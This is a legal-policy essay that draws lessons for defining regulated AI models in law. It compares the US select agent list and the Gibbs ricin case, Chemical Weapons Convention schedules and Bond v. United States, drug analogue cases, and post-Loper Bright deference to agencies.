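A court enforcing the new chip rule has to add up processors. Courts usually have even less to do under the US rules on dangerous germs and toxins, which list most of the substances they cover by name. If a chemist testifies that a powder is ricin, a poison found in castor beans, nobody has to prove that ricin is dangerous.

### How the list works

The Federal Select Agent Program controls biological agents and toxins that the government considers a severe threat. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists those that endanger people (title 42, part 73 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or CFR), and the Department of Agriculture has matching rules for animals (9 CFR part 121) and plants (7 CFR part 331). The HHS list had 36 entries in August 2026, according to *Select Agents and Toxins* in the eCFR, the CFR's online edition. Eight more "overlap"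 agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, come under both departments.

When HHS decides whether to list an agent, Congress requires it to consider how the agent affects human health, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments work. Officials therefore judge the danger once, in a public rulemaking, and a jury only has to decide whether the defendant had the listed agent.

Nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate of registration. Each certificate covers particular agents and activities at one physical location and lasts at most three years. The Justice Department screens the people who will have access.

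Researchers, doctors, vets and manufacturers can hold small amounts of some toxins without registering. The limit for ricin is 1,000 milligrams in total under one person's control at any time, so a scientist cannot avoid it by dividing the stock among several freezers. A quantity limit like this would not work for AI models, because anyone with one copy can make more.

A list of names would be easy to evade if a laboratory could alter a listed virus slightly and give it a new name. The HHS rules therefore also cover genetically modified versions of listed agents, as well as genetic material that "can produce infectious forms" of a listed virus. That phrase is a narrow capability definition, and it works because it applies to one named virus at a time and specialists largely agree on how to determine whether genetic material meets it.

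HHS can exclude a weakened strain from the select agent rules if an applicant shows that it poses no severe threat. The exclusion ends if anyone manipulates the strain in a way that restores its virulence. An AI law could apply the same rule to a model that has lost a dangerous ability. This would close the gap that SB 53 leaves for people who restore such abilities by fine-tuning. A model that only refuses dangerous requests should not qualify for the exclusion, because it still has the ability.

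Congress requires HHS to review the list at least every two years, but reviews can take much longer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is part of HHS, opened one in 2020 and finished it in December 2024 by publishing *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*. HHS can act faster in an emergency. In November 2021 it added certain laboratory-made hybrids of two coronaviruses through a rule that took effect immediately.

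Listing a new agent can put people who already hold it in violation, so HHS gives them time to comply. When it listed three viruses in October 2012, it allowed 60 days to report having them and 180 days to meet the full requirements. S. 5493 would need a similar period for developers whose existing models turned out to have a banned trait.

### The Gibbs case

In February 2017, William Christopher Gibbs drove to a hospital in Fannin County, Georgia, because he feared he had exposed himself to ricin. Officers found a bottle in his car that tested positive. About two weeks earlier, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019), police had stopped him for running a stop sign, found seeds in his glove compartment and given them back.

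Prosecutors charged Gibbs under 18 U.S.C. 175b(c), which punishes anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without registering. The maximum sentence is five years. The statute defined "select agent" through another subsection, which referred to agents listed "in sections 73.4 and 73.5" of the HHS regulations. When Congress wrote those numbers in December 2004, section 73.4 contained the HHS list and section 73.5 contained the overlap list.

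Three months later HHS reorganised its regulations. It moved its own list, including ricin, to section 73.3 and the overlap list to 73.4, and used 73.5 for exemptions. Congress had timed its amendment to take effect with the new HHS rule in April 2005, so the reference was wrong from the day it took effect. Apparently nobody in government corrected it for 14 years.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Gibbs's public defender noticed the mismatch. Prosecutors argued that the mismatch was a clerical error and that letting Gibbs go would be absurd. Judge Richard Story dismissed the charge on 21 September 2018. He reasoned that Congress had had ample time to fix the law and might have decided that merely possessing ricin was not bad enough to be a federal crime, as quoted in WSOC-TV's *Ricin charges dropped against Georgia white supremacist* (2018).

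That explanation is hard to believe. The statute covered "non-overlap" agents, but after the renumbering neither section it named listed any. The House committee later wrote that Congress clearly had not intended the result. Story's decision is still easy to defend, because people should be able to learn what is a crime by reading the law, and judges are reluctant to extend a criminal statute to fix its drafters' mistakes. The Supreme Court took the same position a year later in *Davis*.

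By then Gibbs had spent 20 months in jail, according to the Associated Press' *Judge rules North Georgia man's ricin possession didn't break law* (2018). He stayed there on a state misdemeanour charge and a probation violation. Georgia had added ricin to its own list of banned toxins a few months after his arrest, too late for the change to apply to him.

Ebola virus and the plague bacterium were also on the list that HHS had moved, so on Story's reading the federal registration offence did not cover them any more than it covered ricin. Prosecutors elsewhere had not noticed the gap. The Justice Department's *Little Rock Man Indicted After Producing Deadly Toxin Ricin* (2018) announced a charge under the same statute and cited section 73.3, which the statute did not mention.

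Congress fixed the law in July 2019. It now covers any agent that HHS lists "under part 73", so HHS can renumber the sections within that part without changing what is a crime.

The old text had also identified the list by the statute that authorises it, section 351A of the Public Health Service Act. That description would have been enough wherever HHS printed the list, so the section numbers only created a risk that the reference would fail. An AI law could easily repeat the mistake by defining a capability as a score on a named version of a test, because evaluators replace a test once the best models pass nearly all of it. The drafter should instead name the official who maintains the test and the legal power used to do so, and specify what happens when a new version appears.

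If a criminal law refers to a list that officials can change, those officials can change what is criminal. The Supreme Court accepted this for illegal drugs in *Touby v. United States* (1991), partly because Congress had told the Attorney General what to consider before adding a drug to the list. A law that gave an agency no criteria for listing AI models would be easier to challenge in court.

### A precise number without a method

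In the same 2004 Act, Congress created a separate offence for the smallpox virus, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. It covers any "virus that can cause human smallpox", a capability definition that scientists can apply without much argument. It also covers any "derivative" of the variola major strain that contains more than 85 percent of the gene sequence of variola major or variola minor.

The 85 percent threshold worried HHS. According to the Justice Department's *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008), scientists had no agreed way to interpret such comparisons, and by at least one method, related viruses, including the one used to make smallpox vaccine, might exceed the threshold. In 2006, a federal biosecurity advisory board had recommended repealing the offence.

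The department's lawyers concluded that a "derivative" is something people make from the smallpox virus, which excludes its natural relatives, so they never had to decide how to calculate the percentage. Their opinion guides federal prosecutors but does not bind courts. A law that set a threshold of 85 percent on an AI benchmark would have the same defect unless it specified the prompts, the token budget and the scoring.

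### Punishing the purpose

Another federal law, 18 U.S.C. 175, does not rely on a list of agents. It makes possessing any biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon" a crime punishable by up to life in prison. A lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of 10 years, covers possessing a type or quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. The definition of "biological agent" includes any microorganism capable of causing disease, which would cover samples in almost any hospital laboratory, but the purpose requirement keeps the law from covering ordinary work.

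Samuel Crump, one of two Georgia men convicted in 2014 over a plot to kill federal officials with ricin, argued that this law was too vague because an ordinary person would not know that it was illegal to have a castor bean. In *United States v. Samuel J. Crump* (2015), the Eleventh Circuit rejected the argument as applied to him, holding that the law gave fair warning to someone who had the beans, knew how to extract the poison and intended to kill people with it. The opinion is short and unpublished, so it has limited weight as precedent, but it fits *Hoffman Estates* because Crump could not rely on the uncertainty facing an innocent gardener.

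The Second Circuit also upheld Cheng Le's conviction under this law for trying to buy ricin online from an undercover FBI agent. Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Affirms Conviction Under Biological Weapons Act* explains that his constitutional argument concerned Congress's power to punish purely local conduct, so the case adds little on vagueness.

A purpose-based offence would work well against people who use AI models to plan attacks. It would rarely apply to developers, because a company selling a general-purpose model can show a peaceful purpose. It also would not help an official decide before release whether a model is too dangerous to sell. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a purpose test with lists, but its purpose test also depends on what someone intends to do with a chemical.

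### Research that might create something worse

Neither approach fits a scientist with good intentions whose experiment might make a pathogen more dangerous. The resulting pathogen may not be on any list, and it doesn't exist yet when officials have to decide whether to fund the work. A developer planning a training run is in a similar position.

The 2024 US policy on such research relied on predictions. Its strictest category covered experiments "reasonably anticipated" to create or enhance a pathogen "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" in people. An outcome was reasonably anticipated if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not have to be confident it would happen, but highly unlikely outcomes did not count, even if they were technically possible.

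In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days. The order defined the term as research that could have significant societal consequences and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than 14 months after the order. It describes itself as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, but it leaves the select agent rules in place.

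The new policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes, if the research could also result in significant negative consequences for society. Research that "could potentially" have such a result needs approval from an independent review body. The policy defines "has the potential", using the same expert-expectation test that the 2024 policy applied to "reasonably anticipated", but it does not define "substantial risk" or "could potentially". It also requires researchers to stop work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous research.

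If the relevant experts think an experiment has a 2 percent chance of making a virus spread more easily, some people would call that non-trivial and others highly unlikely. The policy doesn't establish whether it is substantial. The classification determines whether the project can go ahead freely, needs a review or loses its funding.

Even scientists who wanted tighter rules objected to this uncertainty. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist and longtime advocate of stricter oversight, warns in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks it is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. According to the report, researchers cannot easily tell in advance whether an experiment would break the rules. Officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025, about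 half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those suspensions suggest that officials facing vague wording will sometimes stop work that few experts consider a pandemic risk.

Lead scientists must also certify their own predictions by attesting in writing whether a proposal meets the definitions, and must report within 24 hours if work under way may have become prohibited research. An institution that fails to comply can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover triple damages for knowingly false claims. A judge could therefore have to decide whether a scientist's prediction was knowingly false or an honest mistake.

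The policy would be hard to challenge as vague because it sets conditions on grants. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court tolerated imprecise criteria for arts funding that it said could raise serious vagueness problems in a criminal law. Wording that survives as a grant condition might therefore not survive in a criminal law like S. 5493.

The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up review panels. The 2025 suspensions remain in effect until the guidance and the review system are in place. The policy doesn't ban privately funded research; such a ban would require legislation. It also exempts purely computational work, including AI models that design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but it covers proposals to make such an agent in a laboratory.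 Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new government group will monitor the use of AI in this field instead.

### Could a law list AI models by name?

A pathogen or toxin has a fairly stable identity. A ricin sample stays ricin whoever holds it and however large the budget of the laboratory testing it. An investigator can also identify an AI model's parameters exactly by comparing files, but the model's capability changes with its token budget, tools and any further training.

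A law could still list models by name if the agency published the conditions under which it had tested them and the listing also covered versions produced by further training. The select agent rules on modified organisms are a good precedent for covering those versions. But further training may make a model weaker or stronger, so the law would also need an exclusion procedure like the one for weakened strains. That procedure would have to reach decisions in weeks, because a review that takes more than four years would come far too late.

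Registration would be the hardest part to copy because it depends on a small number of laboratories holding physical samples in known places. A few companies hold the weights of the leading closed models, so an agency could inspect their security in much the same way. But if a developer had already published a model's weights, the agency could not know who had copies, and mostly those willing to comply would meet a 60-day deadline to report their copies.

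## What do chemical weapons schedules teach?

Ricin is also on the lists attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that 193 countries have joined to ban chemical weapons. Unlike the select agent rules, which apply only to listed toxins, the Convention's ban also covers unlisted chemicals.

### A broad ban and three lists

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a "toxic chemical" as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless they are "intended for purposes not prohibited" and their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical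 weapons, and law enforcement.

A definition based only on whether a chemical "can cause death" sets no limit on the dose, so it would cover table salt. The purpose test excludes salt kept for cooking. The wording on types and quantities makes that test easier to apply, because an inspector can compare what someone holds with what they claim to be doing. For example, a laboratory would find it hard to justify holding two tonnes of nerve agent to test antidotes. An AI law could use a similar check. If a company had trained a model on thousands of working cyberattacks, its claim that the model was a customer service assistant would be hard to believe.

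Under Article II, the Convention's three lists, called schedules, instead identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures", meaning declarations and inspections. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and have been developed or used mainly as weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a gas used in the First World War and now used to make plastics. Some entries cover whole families of related chemicals. Countries must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, so even the inspection system does not depend entirely on the schedules.

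The schedules do not limit the ban, so a country cannot escape it by choosing an unlisted poison. According to Chemistry World, the use of chlorine in Syria breached the treaty although chlorine is not on any schedule. The use of the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, England, in 2018 also breached the treaty, although the schedules did not yet include Novichok.

Schedule 3 is the closest parallel to a general-purpose AI model. Phosgene can kill, but manufacturers have good reasons to make it, so the Convention allows this and requires their governments to declare the large plants and accept inspections. These duties apply even when a company's purposes are entirely peaceful. An AI law built this way would ban using or building any model as a weapon, and separately require the developers of listed models to report on them and admit inspectors.

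The Convention also defines a capability and specifies how to measure it. A plant can count as a chemical weapons production facility if it makes a Schedule 1 chemical, or an unlisted one that has weapons uses and almost no peaceful ones. The definition excludes plants that can make less than 1 tonne of the chemical a year. "Production capacity" means the output shown in test runs "under conditions optimized for maximum quantity" or, if no such figure exists, the plant's theoretical design output. Inspectors therefore do not have to rely on what a plant produced last year. An equivalent AI definition would measure capability under full elicitation and include a fallback for untested models.

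### Adding Novichok to the list

To amend the main text of the Convention, a special conference must adopt the change with no country voting against it, and countries must then ratify it. Article XV, reproduced by the University of Oslo, sets a faster procedure for the schedules. A country proposes a change, the OPCW's Director-General evaluates it within 60 days, and the 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation within another 90. If the council recommends the change and no country objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a country objects, the proposal goes to the annual conference of all members.

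Members first used this procedure after the Salisbury attack. The United States and others proposed adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and Russia made its own proposal. Russia objected to one of the council's two decisions and Burundi to the other, so both went to the conference (CBW Events, 2019). Russia then suggested changes to part of its proposal, which made a deal possible. On 27 November 2019 the members adopted both proposals by consensus, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019). UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) notes that members were openly accusing each other of breaking the treaty at the time.

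Costanzi Research reports that the change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. It made the new chemicals subject to the declarations and inspections described in OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). The general purpose criterion already covered Novichok, so the delay did not make it legal. If a list is the only thing that makes conduct illegal, conduct missing from the list stays legal until the list is updated.

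### The thumb burn that became a chemical weapons case

The general purpose criterion was written for governments and armies. Congress copied it almost word for word into 18 U.S.C. 229, a criminal law that applies to everyone. A violation can bring any number of years in prison, or the death penalty if someone dies.

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and ordered another toxic chemical from Amazon. Over about seven months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. Haynes could easily see the chemicals and avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. The local police took no action, but postal inspectors installed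 cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and she received a six-year sentence.

The literal definition covered what Bond did. Both chemicals could cause death or harm, and hurting a rival is not a peaceful purpose. All nine Supreme Court justices nevertheless ruled for her in *Bond v. United States* (2014).

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the law did not cover her crime. He wrote that "an educated user of English" would not say Bond had used a chemical weapon. On the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the family goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would commit a serious federal crime. The law implemented a treaty about warfare and terrorism, and Pennsylvania could have prosecuted the assault under its own laws. Roberts found the law ambiguous because its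 definition was broad, applying it literally would have serious consequences, and there was no need to do so. Courts expect Congress to be clear when it extends federal power over local crime, so he read the law narrowly.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the text was clear and the law unconstitutional as applied to Bond. He argued that a statutory definition replaces a word's ordinary meaning, since otherwise there would be little point in writing one. He also thought the majority had created a vagueness problem by turning a law that was "merely broad" into one that was "broad and unintelligible". Under the majority's reading, guilt depends on whether an ordinary person would associate the chemical with warfare and on the circumstances of its use. Scalia asked what would happen if someone put kitchen detergent in a neighbourhood water fountain.

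Scalia had the better argument about the statute's wording, and his warning matters for AI laws. When a court narrows a definition after the fact, it helps the defendant but tells the next person little about what the law covers. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know that beforehand.

*Bond* still gives developers an argument against a sweeping capability definition, because the ordinary meaning of the defined term can limit the definition. A developer charged under S. 5493 over a poker program could say that no educated user of English would call it a precursor to superintelligence. The argument would be much weaker for a leading general-purpose model, especially since the bill's sponsors have said that today's models already show one of the banned traits. It would also be harder to make under a law that uses a neutral term like "covered model", which has no ordinary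 meaning for a judge to use.

Developers could not rely on all of Roberts's reasoning, because training a frontier model is not a local assault. Roberts called the case unusual and his analysis limited, but the law professor Michael Dorf warned in *Why Can't Consequences Create Ambiguity?* (Dorf on Law, 2014) that Roberts might have created a general rule requiring a clear statement whenever a federal law enters an area that states traditionally regulate. If courts took that view, a federal AI law covering ordinary fraud or consumer protection would need to say so plainly.

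### "Substantially similar" drugs

Drug law tests another way of covering things that nobody has listed, which is to ban whatever resembles a listed item. The Controlled Substances Act has five schedules of drugs. By the 1980s underground chemists were altering listed drugs slightly to make new ones that were legal and had much the same effect. Congress responded in 1986 with the Analogue Act. If a substance is meant for people to consume, the law treats it as a Schedule I drug when it meets the definition of an analogue. The definition has three parts:

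- its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II
- its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to or greater than that of such a drug
- the seller represents or intends that it has such an effect.

The parts are joined by "or", but most courts require the similar structure plus one of the other two. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), Lewis Babcock, a federal trial judge in Colorado, explained that a similar effect alone could make concentrated caffeine or alcohol an illegal analogue, and a seller's claim alone could do the same for powdered sugar passed off as cocaine.

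Damon Forbes and others allegedly sold AET, which Upjohn marketed as an antidepressant in 1960 and later withdrew because of side effects. Chemical suppliers still sold it openly. The government argued that it was an analogue of two listed hallucinogens, but its own chemists disagreed with each other. One focused on the chemical family that all three substances share, while another compared a different part of the molecules and found them not substantially similar. The defence's experts also concluded that a chemist could not turn either listed drug into AET through minor changes.

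They disagreed because "similar" has no scientific measure until someone decides which features matter. Two molecules can share a core but differ elsewhere, and a small change can sometimes destroy a drug's effect. *How Similar Is Substantially Similar?*, a letter to a forensic science journal, had made the same complaint about the new law, quoting Humpty Dumpty's claim that a word means just what he chooses it to mean.

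Babcock found the law vague as applied to AET and dismissed the case. Scientists could not agree even on a method for judging similarity, so a seller could not find out the answer in advance. The same prosecutors' office had declined to charge Forbes in 1990 over the same conduct, citing the chemist who found no similarity. Babcock saw that only the people making the decision had changed since then. He added that guilt would depend on a "battle of the experts".

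Other courts have not followed him. The Eleventh Circuit rejected an argument based on *Forbes* in *United States v. Carlson* (1996). In *United States v. Roberts* (2004), the Second Circuit reversed a trial judge's dismissal for vagueness in a case where the substance differed from the listed drug by only two atoms. According to the *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, 2024), the appeals courts had "uniformly rejected" such challenges by 2024.

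That brief defended the convictions of Benjamin Galecki and Charles Ritchie, whose company sold a smokable product called "spice" as potpourri. The company charged more than 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri and gave its products names like "DefCon 5 Total Annihilation". When officials listed one of its ingredients, it switched to another. The jury convicted them over an ingredient called XLR-11 but acquitted them over another alleged analogue, so the jurors evidently did not treat every unlisted chemical as similar to a listed one.

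In *USA v. Galecki* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld the law as applied to XLR-11. It held that prosecutors can prove structural similarity by showing that two substances share a significant core and that the remaining differences do not materially change their "relevant characteristics". Requiring a similar effect also limits how different the structures can be. The jury compared both the structure and the effect of XLR-11 with those of a single listed drug.

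Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to reverse, arguing that the law was vague as applied and that appeals courts used different tests of similarity. The government replied that juries often choose between experts, and that the American Chemical Society had told Congress that chemists could interpret the phrase. This reply is convincing when experts use the same method and get different answers, but less so in a case like *Forbes*, where they disagreed about what to compare.

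### What the seller has to know

Babcock had also relied on his view that the government did not need to prove that a seller knew about the similarity. The U.S. Supreme Court later required proof of knowledge in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had supplied "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Virginia. The Court held that prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing either that defendants knew the substance was controlled, even if they did not know what it was, or that they knew the features that make it an analogue, even if they did not know the law existed.

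Roberts wrote separately to question whether knowing a drug's identity should be enough. He asked readers which of two cough medicines, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. The answer is hydrocodone, but many people would have to guess.

The Court repeated that a knowledge requirement eases vagueness concerns, but it added that if the similarity test were indeterminate, McFadden's stricter version of the requirement would not fix it. That supports the argument against relying on a knowledge requirement to cure the vagueness of a phrase like "could lead to" superintelligence.

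Under the rule in *McFadden*, a developer's own test results would be important evidence, because a company that has measured its model's abilities knows the relevant facts whether or not it has read the statute. This could tempt companies to avoid testing. The Ninth Circuit's decision suggests a remedy, because it approved a jury instruction that deliberate ignorance could be treated as knowledge. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company suspected what testing would reveal.

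Drug cases also show how a list of alternatives can ease the prosecution's burden. In *United States v. Requena* (2020), the Second Circuit held that jurors did not have to agree on which of six substances was the analogue to convict the defendants of conspiracy. Prosecutors under S. 5493 might argue that jurors need not agree on which of the six banned traits a system has. Developers would answer that each trait is a separate element of the crime. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that says whether jurors must agree on the trait.

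### Fentanyl and the move to structure

In July 2025, Congress stopped relying on resemblance to control one large group of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the Drug Enforcement Administration had long been able to treat unlisted relatives of fentanyl as analogues, but said that this could be less effective than listing them. In 2018 the agency temporarily placed a whole class of them in Schedule I, covering thousands of chemicals that meet specific structural criteria. Congress extended the order several times, then made it permanent in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025).

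A chemist can now check whether a sample meets the written criteria without having to decide how much similarity is enough. The Attorney General may publish a list of chemicals that fit, but a chemical missing from the list is still illegal if it meets the criteria. The Chemical Weapons Convention also combines a list with a general rule, but its rule is based on purpose instead of chemical structure.

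A class defined by chemical structure matches danger less closely. Critics say the class may include chemicals that have no effect on the body and miss dangerous opioids with a different structure. Officials do not know the effects of many chemicals in it. Some bills would have created a fast way to remove substances that prove harmless, but the 2025 law did not. A 2019 bill would instead have covered a class of opioids based on how they act in the body.

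AI lawmakers face a similar choice. A compute threshold, like the fentanyl class, is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. A capability definition, like the 2019 bill, targets the danger but requires someone to measure an effect.

### "Similar or greater performance"

SB 1047's discarded test covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. It had the resemblance problem, and almost no such 2024 models existed for comparison. In a drug case, the prosecution at least has to name a real listed drug, which both sides can examine.

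Naming a real reference model would help, but the parties could still dispute the comparison. Suppose that a law covers any model with "similar or greater performance" than a named one, and that the two models get these scores out of 100:

| Test | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70 | 50 |
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 72 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 91 |
| Average | 70 | 71 |

The new model has the higher average and scores higher on two of the three tests, but it is much worse at biology. If the legislature was worried about biological weapons, the model probably should not be covered, and if it was worried about hacking, it should. Experts could agree on every score in the table and still disagree about the answer, much as the chemists in *Forbes* did.

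The Ninth Circuit's focus on "relevant characteristics" suggests that the law should name the dangerous ability and compare models on that ability alone, using a fixed test and a stated margin. A rule covering any model that scores no more than 5 points below the reference model on the cyberattack test would have a cut-off of 55, so it would cover the new model, which scores 72. The same rule for the biology test would have a cut-off of 65, so it would not cover the new model, which scores 50. Mathematics scores would not affect either result.

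Courts should also not accept general performance as proof of a dangerous ability. In a 2015 drug case, *United States v. Makkar*, Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, found that a trial judge had wrongly let jurors infer that the defendants knew a drug was similar in structure to a controlled substance because they knew it was similar in effect. Prelogar and colleagues describe the error as merging two separate requirements. A prosecutor who used a model's high mathematics score to prove hacking ability would make a similar mistake.

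The closest AI equivalent to chemical structure may be a model's origin. Training records or a comparison of the weights would often settle whether a developer made a model by further training a listed one. As with fentanyl, a class defined by origin would include some harmless members, such as a version trained only to translate recipes, and it would miss an equally dangerous model that another company built from scratch.

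## How far do courts defer to an agency's technical finding?

A law that compares new models with a reference model needs someone to run the tests, and Congress would probably give that job to a federal agency. If the agency found that a model was covered, the developer could ask a court to set the finding aside. The court would have to decide what the statute's words mean, then whether the model meets them. Judges used to defer to agencies on both questions, giving the agency's view extra weight or simply accepting it. Since 2024 they have decided the meaning for themselves, but they still usually accept a technical finding that the agency has explained well.

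### Who decides what the words mean?

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named for a 1984 case, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have chosen another. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the Court that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide questions of law themselves, and that a statute has one best meaning, fixed when Congress passes it.

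Judges can still find an agency's reading of a statute persuasive. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), that reading carries more weight if the agency studied the question thoroughly, reasoned well and has been consistent. *Loper Bright* noted that an agency's reading can be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. An AI agency could help a judge interpret "capable of" by explaining how testers elicit a model's full ability. Its reading would carry less weight if it changed with every new model.

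Congress can avoid the problem by expressly giving an agency the power to define a term. *Loper Bright* cites a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI law might use similar language for dangerous capabilities. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives another example, federal pesticide law, which defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. Under such a law, a court checks whether the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and had sensible reasons, not whether its definition is the best one.

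*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that an agency with power to update a compute threshold might not be able to switch to some other measure after a technical breakthrough, so the delegation has to be broad enough to allow that change. According to Van Arsdale and Frazier, a regulation that adopts an outside standard must name a particular version, and the regulation does not change when the standard does. Amending the rule for each new version may take an agency from six months to more than four years, unless Congress allows a faster procedure. Congress can also adopt future versions directly, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the *United States Pharmacopoeia*.

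Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in *Loper Bright*, predicted that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding "what rules are going to constrain the development of A.I." *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that she overstated the effect somewhat, because Congress can still expressly delegate authority to agencies. That is right, but Congress can do so only for ambiguities it anticipates.

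### The electric motor case, then and now

The dispute over whether a "small electric motor" can exceed 1 horsepower centered on an industry standard. Congress had defined the term as a type of general-purpose motor "built in a two-digit frame number series" under a 1987 standard. The manufacturers' association that sued had written that standard. A frame number describes the size of a motor's mounting and housing, not its power.

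In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Department of Energy* (2011), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the department's rule under *Chevron*, so it did not have to decide which side had read the definition correctly.

A court hearing the case for the first time now would have to decide for itself what the term means. The department could argue that Congress had implicitly let it define the term, because the law requires it to set testing requirements and efficiency standards for small motors. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this argument as less likely to succeed than the old one. The judges would then compare the two readings, probably with engineers' evidence about what the 1987 standard meant to people who used it. The department might still win, since Congress's wording concerns the frame and doesn't mention horsepower, but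 the court would have to find the department's reading correct, whereas in 2011 it only had to be reasonable.

Losing in court would also hurt an agency more than it used to. Under *Chevron*, an agency could often change its reading later, even after a court had accepted a different one. Now, once a court has settled the best meaning of a term, the agency is stuck with it until Congress acts. That would seriously hamper an AI agency enforcing an undefined phrase like "advanced model", because a reading settled in 2027 might make little sense by 2030. The Energy Department's motor rule is safer, because *Loper Bright* left earlier *Chevron* decisions standing, including the 2011 ruling that protects it. No court has ruled on an AI capability definition.

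### Who decides whether a model fits?

Courts review an agency's findings under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard of the Administrative Procedure Act. Judges check whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, considered the important parts of the problem and gave an explanation that connects the evidence to the decision, not whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

*Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) is the strongest precedent for deferring to an agency when the science is uncertain. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak, which nobody could know because no permanent storage site existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent because the Commission had admitted the uncertainty, explained its choice and made cautious assumptions elsewhere.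 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A forecast of what criminals could do with a new AI model seems to be such a prediction.

The Supreme Court was just as deferential in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court found the study inadequate because it did not fully analyse the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway might bring. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts should not "micromanage" such choices if they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. He distinguished *Loper Bright*, under which judges interpret statutes for themselves, from cases where an agency uses discretion that a statute gives it, in which courts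 defer. The precedent is less useful for a ban on a model than for a decision about how much testing to do, because the environmental law in *Seven County* requires only a study and does not determine the result.

Deference does not protect an agency that fails to explain itself. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), decided less than three weeks after *Baltimore Gas*, the same Court reviewed regulators' decision to scrap a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The regulators doubted that the belts would work, but they had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone, so the Court sent the decision back. In *Baltimore Gas*, by contrast, the nuclear regulators had considered the question before reaching a debatable answer.

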